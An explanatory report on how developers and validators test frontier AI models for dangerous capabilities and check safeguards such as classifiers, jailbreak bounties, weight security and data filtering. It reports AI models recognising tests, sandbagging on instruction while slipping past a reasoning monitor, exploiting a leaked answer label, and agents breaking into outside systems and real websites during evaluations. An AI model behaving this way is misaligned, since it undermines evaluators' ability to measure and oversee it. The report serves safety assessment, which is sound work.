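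To elicit a model's best performance, evaluators refine their prompts, give it tools such as web search, and let it reason for longer. They also use "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse requests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, calls for elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company half marks on this point because the company listed its methods without relating them to attackers' efforts.

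The number of attempts an evaluator should count depends on whether an attacker could recognise a success. On a set of creative-biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic kept the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average, since an attacker would not know which answer was right. A hacker can see at once whether an attack program works, so counting the best attempt makes more sense in hacking tests. Someone who downloads a model's weights can make as many attempts as their computers allow. They can also fine-tune the model first, so evaluators need to test fine-tuned versions too.

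### Automated tests, red-teaming and trials

Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model, and they make it easy to compare versions. But they measure what the model can do by itself, and a novice may not be able to make use of those abilities, for instance because they don't know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks, using technical terms, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices.

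In expert red-teaming for capabilities, specialists question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge how useful its answers would be to one. They can follow up a surprising answer, or spot a mistake that would ruin an attack. Their verdict depends heavily on who they are and how long they have. When Anthropic checked whether Opus 4 could help experts invent new biological weapons, it relied partly on one specialist who spent two days with the model.

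A controlled trial of uplift comes closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. Researchers have one group do a task with the model and another do it without, then compare how far they get. These trials are slow and expensive, and few companies had run them by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one.

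*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* reports the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a real laboratory. Its main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, which virologists use to make viruses from genetic material. Access to language models did not improve the completion rate, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The participants with models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the protocols. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading.

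That is some evidence that models from mid-2025 did not greatly help untrained novices, but it is much weaker evidence about models from late 2026.

Researchers can avoid laboratory work by testing people on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. A trial like this can cover many topics, but it can't show whether anyone could do the physical work in a laboratory.

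### Ruling a level out and showing that a model has reached it

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is easy enough that any model above the threshold should pass it, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. Passing is weak evidence, because a model below the threshold might pass too. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 were rule-out tests, since rule-in tests usually require trials with people.

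A model can fail a test because the evaluator elicited its abilities poorly. A success counts however the evaluator obtained it, unless the model cheated or had seen the answer. Showing that a model is below a level therefore takes more work than accepting a clear demonstration that the model has reached it.

It also takes many failures. Suppose a model fails a task in all 30 of 30 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^30. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

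(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that fails all 30 trials could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. After 300 trials without a success, this upper limit falls to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the limit well.

Even a 1% success rate can be too high, because a person who makes 100 attempts and can recognise a success has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one.

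The calculation accounts only for chance. It assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real task. If an evaluator runs one badly written prompt 300 times, the model may fail every time for the same reason, and the 1% limit will apply only to that prompt.

### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4 had reached its lower threshold for weapons, which would require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's main tests for biological weapons gave mixed results.

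| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning a biological attack | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score, significant from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was an earlier model |
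| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| DNA designs that evade screening | A workable design that several screening methods miss | None |

In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which gives the ratio of 2.53. Every participant made at least one error that counted as a critical failure.

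The ratio was slightly below the 2.8 line. The same result with Opus 4 would have reached the line if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points either side of each average. The trial could have helped to rule ASL-3 out, but with the control group at 25%, the ratio could not have reached the upper line of 5. Even perfect plans from the group using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4.

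Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, along with critical errors in the model's answers that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy called for stronger protection unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, described the danger as a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, gaining a far more destructive weapon.

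Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests and replies, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which makes such a large file harder to steal unnoticed. Anthropic kept the option of removing these protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, at ASL-2.

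Anthropic was right to treat doubt as a reason for more protection. But as its models began to pass the rule-out tests, the company entered what it later called the "zone of ambiguity".

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Cybersecurity evaluators have an advantage over biologists because they can let a model carry out a real attack on machines they control. OpenAI's case that Astra had reached its Critical threshold rested largely on such attacks.

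OpenAI began with automated tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

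The most direct evidence came from long attacks on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

In 29 hours, Astra found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the core of an operating system and use one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

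Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successful attacks on two, so the rating involves some judgement about whether Astra could repeat them elsewhere. The failures in Irregular's tests are not strong evidence that it couldn't. If the seven hardest challenges count as independent trials, no successes in seven is consistent with a true success rate of up to 35%. The successful attacks are better evidence, and the Critical rating seems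 justified. If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, criminals could have gained the same abilities, which would have been worse than the delay caused by a mistaken Critical rating.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks that summer because of an accident during a capability test. Agents attempting a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym had broken into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved. The company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

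OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also extended its monitoring to all outside sessions in which the model uses tools. For later ExploitGym tests, OpenAI used an updated version that keeps the test environment offline. Evaluators also need to contain the models they test for dangerous abilities.

### How the tests go wrong

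Weak elicitation is the hardest fault to see from a score alone. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought there was only a small risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. A validator can ask for a record of the methods the evaluators tried, and look for scores that jump when the prompt or tools change.

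Helpful-only versions of a model do not always score higher than the finished versions. On one of the virology tasks for Opus 4, the finished models did better. Evaluators should therefore test both and use the higher result.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic used one programming task to rule out a certain level of ability if a model succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%), and Anthropic stopped using the task for this purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that comparing each model with the previous one instead has the same weakness as a baseline that moves with each release.

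Developers can replace a saturated test, but they then have to set a cutoff score for the new one. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new biology tests aimed at its Critical threshold and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the cutoffs. OpenAI said the cutoffs were difficult to set and called them preliminary. Astra scored below all three.

Tests can accidentally reveal information about their answers. In a protein-design test that OpenAI is retiring, each question had five options, and the model was not supposed to know that only one was correct. Some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

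Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found signs of this in the written reasoning of 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 51%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but concluded this was not substantial evidence either way, partly because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

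A model can score below its true ability on a capability test by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11% of the sandbagging. The same monitor caught nearly all of the sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

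These experiments show that Astra can hold back when instructed to, but not that it did so in the tests that set its level. They still weaken OpenAI's findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because those findings depend on low scores. The Critical rating for cybersecurity is unaffected, since a model cannot produce a working attack by underperforming.

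Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on the test task to look for abilities it does not show when prompted.

### Safety margins and re-testing

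A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. It becomes outdated when the developer trains the model further, when someone builds better software around it, or when users can afford to let it reason for longer.

METR's template recommends a safety margin wide enough to cover weak elicitation, improvements after release and errors in past assessments. Suppose a level begins at 60% on some test, and a model scores 45%. If better tools added 12 points to an earlier model's score within a year, and the measurement could be off by 5, the developer should plan for 62%. It therefore cannot rule the level out, even though the measured score is 15 points below the threshold.

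Developers can set triggers for re-testing to catch changes that a margin may not cover. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice, has developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they define in advance. These can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses when it runs, or what tools it has. Developers must complete a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market. METR's template recommends testing at each doubling of effective compute and before the developer uses the model to run significant internal operations.

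Frequent testing can conflict with thorough testing. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Six months is a long time at the current pace of progress, so other events, such as a new model version or a major new tool, also need to trigger testing.

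Re-testing helps less after an open-weight release, because the developer can do little about a worse result except warn people. The margin at release therefore has to cover the better tools and fine-tuning methods that people will apply to the weights for as long as anyone uses them.

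## Checking the safeguards, and which of them survive publication of the weights

A developer whose model has reached a high level has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using a company's products or by stealing its weights. Evaluators can test most of the safeguards behind such an argument one at a time. But nearly all of them depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights.

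| Safeguard | What it does | Evidence that it meets a high level | Once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Experts with time and known jailbreaks fail to get sustained, useful help | Travels with the model, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Block dangerous requests and replies | Well-rewarded attackers find no reliable way past them, and they run on every route to the model | Run only if the user installs them |
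| Usage monitoring | Finds misuse that the classifiers missed | Staff quickly detect most of the misuse that testers plant | Stops, because the developer sees no traffic |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep known misusers out | Testers with false identities fail to get in, and banned users fail to return | Stop, because nobody needs an account |
| Rapid repair | Closes a weakness after someone finds it | Records show short gaps between discovery and repair | Reaches only users who install the new version |
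| Protection against theft | Keeps the weights on the developer's servers | Simulated thieves with the right skills fail | Has no further purpose |

### Refusals and classifiers

Evaluators test refusal training by sending dangerous requests, some of them disguised, and grading how useful the replies are. Refusals alone are unlikely to satisfy a high safety level, because anyone can find jailbreaks online that defeat them in most of today's models.

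A non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so Anthropic worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate information on most questions in a subject. A jailbreak that works only once, or makes the answers vague, is much less useful to an attacker. Evaluators should therefore report how many different questions a jailbreak works on and how good the answers are, as well as whether it got past a refusal.

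Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that is part of the model itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. It also warns that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this training, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Researchers are trying to build lasting safeguards into the weights, but a validator should give ordinary refusal training very little credit in an open-weight release.

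Classifiers are harder to get past because they are separate from the model. Anthropic designed its output classifier to update its score with each new word fragment, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Anthropic pays outside hackers to find weaknesses in its classifiers. They try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. An average of more than 100 hackers a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. A bounty provides better evidence than testing against a fixed list of attacks, because it gives skilled people time and a reason to invent new attacks.

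But those people can still miss a lot. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported how an automated attack system compared with the bounty hunters. Anthropic ran the system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. It beat the best human entry on 23 and matched it on the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now test its classifiers much more thoroughly, but the result also suggests that the bounties had made them look stronger than they were. Criminals could build similar systems, so a validator should ask for results from automated attacks as well as from people.

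A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, for example to a business that wants to keep its own copy of the model within limits, but anyone who intends harm can easily switch the classifiers off.

### Monitoring, identity checks and repair

In Anthropic's 2024 design, the classifiers are backed by slower monitoring, in which a small model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. By February 2026, Anthropic had given this monitoring a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. A validator who still relied on the 2024 plan would have overestimated how much the monitoring added to the company's defences.

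Anthropic (2026) published cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which it found people misusing its hosted models. They included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, and some sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The cases show that the company catches some misusers, but not what share. To estimate this share, evaluators can plant simulated misuse in the traffic and measure how much staff find and how soon.

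Detection matters most if the developer can then keep the person out. Developers of dangerous models may therefore check customers' identities or employers, to make it harder for a banned user to open another account. These checks also allow developers to relax the classifiers for people with a good reason to ask about pathogens. In February 2026, one life sciences company could give up to 10,000 of its staff access to Anthropic's models without the blocking classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Government users with US security clearances could also use the models without the classifiers on isolated networks. Any of these exemptions could be misused, so a validator should test the vetting as carefully as the classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals instead of everyone who works there.

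When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the classifiers or change the model's instructions. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a patient misuser could still have 10 to 20 days of access in every 100. The company's argument therefore depended partly on the claim that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, which it had tested only to a limited extent.

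As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of its new classifiers that had become public, which was better than predicted. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix the universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters and other testers reported privately, and it was still working on the latest one. A validator should ask for the dates of each report and repair, because an average repair time can hide one weakness that went unrepaired for months.

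Publishing a model's weights limits the developer's ability to fix faults later. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering and more likely to encourage self-harm, so it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone discovered a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

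### Protecting the weights from theft

Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's external controls. RAND's 2024 scale grades defenses against such theft by the most capable attackers they should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
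| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

The levels are cumulative, and the last two are far more demanding than the rest. A state agency can spend a year on one target, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment before it is delivered.

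OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access and to plant fake weights as bait to detect intruders. Evaluators can test such measures by hiring a team to attempt a theft, ideally with the starting advantages of a real insider. OpenAI also cites its certifications under general information-security standards, which are useful but mostly show that a company follows sound procedures. They do not by themselves show which of the attackers described by RAND the company could stop.

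Validators also need to check which attackers the standard excludes. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic revised the security requirement to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 appears to fall somewhat short of it.

Anthropic is now experimenting with much stronger security. In May 2026, it doubted that moving its work to isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much this isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into comparably strong physical security.

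Open-weight developers also need good security until they publish the weights. Otherwise, a thief could release a model that the developer would have decided to withhold.

### Building a safety case

Testing safeguards separately does not show whether they provide enough protection together. A safety case is a structured argument that connects one main claim to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and other systems that can kill people. The developer states what it believes is safe and under what conditions, divides that main claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. Reviewers can then look for false claims, evidence that does not support its claim, or dangers that no claim covers.

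Anthropic's February 2026 argument about known biological weapons can be set out in this form. Its main claim is that the company's hosted models add very little to the risk of catastrophe.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A non-expert would need help over weeks or months | Threat modelling and advice from specialists | One long session turns out to give enough help |
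| Effective universal jailbreaks are rare | Bounties, red-teaming and searches of criminal forums | Attackers keep a good jailbreak to themselves |
| Misusers cannot easily exploit trusted users' access | Vetting and searches for leaked credentials | The company or a customer vets someone badly |
| Most attackers cannot steal the weights | Security controls | The thief is a state or a sophisticated insider |

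Anthropic was not confident about the first claim. It acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. The classifiers are supposed to block short requests too, but the company was less confident in its protection in that case.

If Anthropic published the weights, the last three claims would be irrelevant, because nobody would need to jailbreak the classifiers, get a trusted account or steal the weights. The first claim could still be true, but it would offer no reassurance, because a person with a private copy could ask it for help every day for months.

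OpenAI requires a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If a hosted model relies on classifiers and bans for safety, those conditions should include the release of its weights.

### Who reviews the argument

Companies do most of the review internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report promptly after that decision. Their approval is necessary only when the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk, in practice the argument that competitors' models would leave the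 world in similar danger anyway.

Internal reviewers know the systems well and can see confidential evidence, but they also know what a delay would cost. Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

External review can correct for some of this. In 2025, Anthropic showed the full text of a pilot risk report to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both whether the cuts in the public version were appropriate. In early 2026, METR reviewed the company's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic then sent a revised version, and METR expected the public text to change accordingly. Reviewers have more influence if a company still has time to correct its argument.

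The current policy makes external review compulsory only in the narrow circumstances described earlier, but its rules for the review itself are fairly strong:

- Reviewers need expertise in dangerous capabilities and the ways that tests can mislead.
- They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.
- The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.
- Anthropic may withhold only what the law requires, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights.
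- Reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and can publish their disagreements if they do not reveal confidential information.

Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days, a short time for a document like the August 2026 Risk Report, which is 186 pages long according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The rules also focus on the report and do not require reviewers to attack the classifiers or try to steal the model weights, so a favourable review could mean only that the report's argument is sound if the company's test results are right. Anthropic has separately committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information.

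### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt to misuse a model has a 1% chance of success. On a hosted service, the developer closes the account after 10 attempts, while someone with a private copy makes 300.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, the same formula as for repeated capability tests.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
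|---|---|---|
| One hosted account | 10 | 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% |
| Five hosted accounts | 50 | 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% |
| Private copy | 300 | 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% |

The model is equally resistant in all three cases. The results differ only because the person gets a different number of tries, so a ban works much better when identity checks make it hard to open a second account.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help us predict the next, but real attempts often fail for a shared reason. For example, one misuser in ten might have a method that works 10% of the time, while the other nine have no method that works. The average success rate would still be 1% per attempt, but the chance that a randomly chosen misuser succeeds at least once would be about 6.5% after 10 attempts and 10% after 300. Most of the extra attempts would use methods that never work.

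Attempts can also become more successful with practice. If the misuser with a private copy learns enough from the first 100 attempts to double the success rate to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 300 rises from 95% to more than 99%. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case, because once it works on one question, it will probably work on most of the others.

A weapons project would need many useful answers. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing one, a person would need 2,000 attempts on average to get 20. At 10 attempts per hosted account, that would take 200 accounts and give the developer 200 chances to notice. On a private copy of the model, a simple program could make the attempts without anyone else knowing.

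The 1% figure is probably far too low for the private copy. The owner of that copy can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and then the main limit is the model's knowledge. The calculation therefore understates the difference between the two forms of access.

A safety level validated for a hosted service does not carry over to the same model when it is released for download. The capability results still apply as a minimum, but the developer has to reassess the safeguards without the ones that run on its servers. DeepSeek's new policy reflects this by requiring separate approval for each release channel. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend treating an open-weight model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than a hosted one. That is reasonable, since releasing the weights gives more people the same ability with fewer obstacles.

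### Hosted controls fail too

A hosted model is only as well protected as its least protected access route. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that hired them screened them too loosely to exclude even less sophisticated attackers. The fault also switched off the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

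When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used one of its models to search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

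The February argument failed because it did not cover the contractor platforms, though it contained evidence that the classifiers were hard to defeat. Anthropic did regularly send identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that all three blocked the same content. A validator should start from a complete list of the ways anyone can reach the model, including staff, contractors and test systems, and run that kind of check on each one.

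In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

Monitoring can fail in a company's own tests as well. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Customers can also sometimes use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safety training without holding the weights.

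These failures weaken the case for trusting hosted models, but publishing the weights is still riskier. Anthropic contained the credential problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and could search the contractors' conversations because it had kept them. A developer that has published its weights can't cut off access to the copies other people run, or search their conversations. Many people can't run or modify the largest open-weight models themselves, because that takes expensive hardware and skilled staff. But one well-resourced group can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for others to use.

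Open-weight models do have an advantage in verification, because independent researchers can download one and test its built-in safeguards, while outsiders have to take a company's word that its classifiers are running. As of August 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of Anthropic's latest Risk Report. The company did have one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review part of the draft against internal records. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair but published the report without addressing it in more detail.

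## Building safeguards into the weights

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make its weights less dangerous. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to do badly on a hazardous subject, or confine what the model learns about the subject to a part that can later be deleted. After pretraining, the developer can train the model to resist tampering or try to erase what it has learned about the subject.

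Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. A developer can only make them harder to undo. Evaluators therefore judge such a safeguard by how much effort it takes to undo and how much useful ability the model loses when it is added.

### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data so that a model never learns dangerous information. An attacker then has to teach it to the model, which is harder than recovering information the model learned but was trained to withhold.

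O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team tried to remove everything related to biological threats from the training data.

The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then decide which of the rest to discard. In the strongest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final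 phase. In a weaker version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but warned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

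The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had added protection only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protection added after pretraining, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters because many people who modify a model don't intend to make it dangerous. One attack, which altered the signals inside the model as it ran, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. It failed on the harder version, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at guessing.

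The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model performed well. A model with a search tool could find such a paper itself.

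O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool. That is fair for isolated facts, but a novice may not know what to search for or how to apply the result. People search less well on subjects they don't know, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether the same is true of large models. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, an unlearning method, the filtered models could no longer use the abstracts. But every defence they tried failed when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

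The team also conceded that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large amount. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full fine-tuning run of this kind takes about 10 hours on a single high-end AI chip, or roughly $50 at $5 an hour. They treat that amount of fine-tuning as enough to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted it, but on either reading computing power is a small obstacle.

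Data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of documents and questions that cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's data needs to be.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Results from other filters have been mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data for some of Anthropic's experimental models. On a test of harmful abilities, this cut the models' margin over random guessing by a third. Casper and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective. They add that developers rarely disclose how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to explain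 why one filter works and another doesn't.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge. It does much less to prevent tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a tendency from almost any training text, while precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. An assessor should not accept good results on biology as evidence that a filter has made a model harder to use for fraud or harassment.

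Developers can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a hazardous sentence can sit in an otherwise useful article. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had more effect on the larger ones. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

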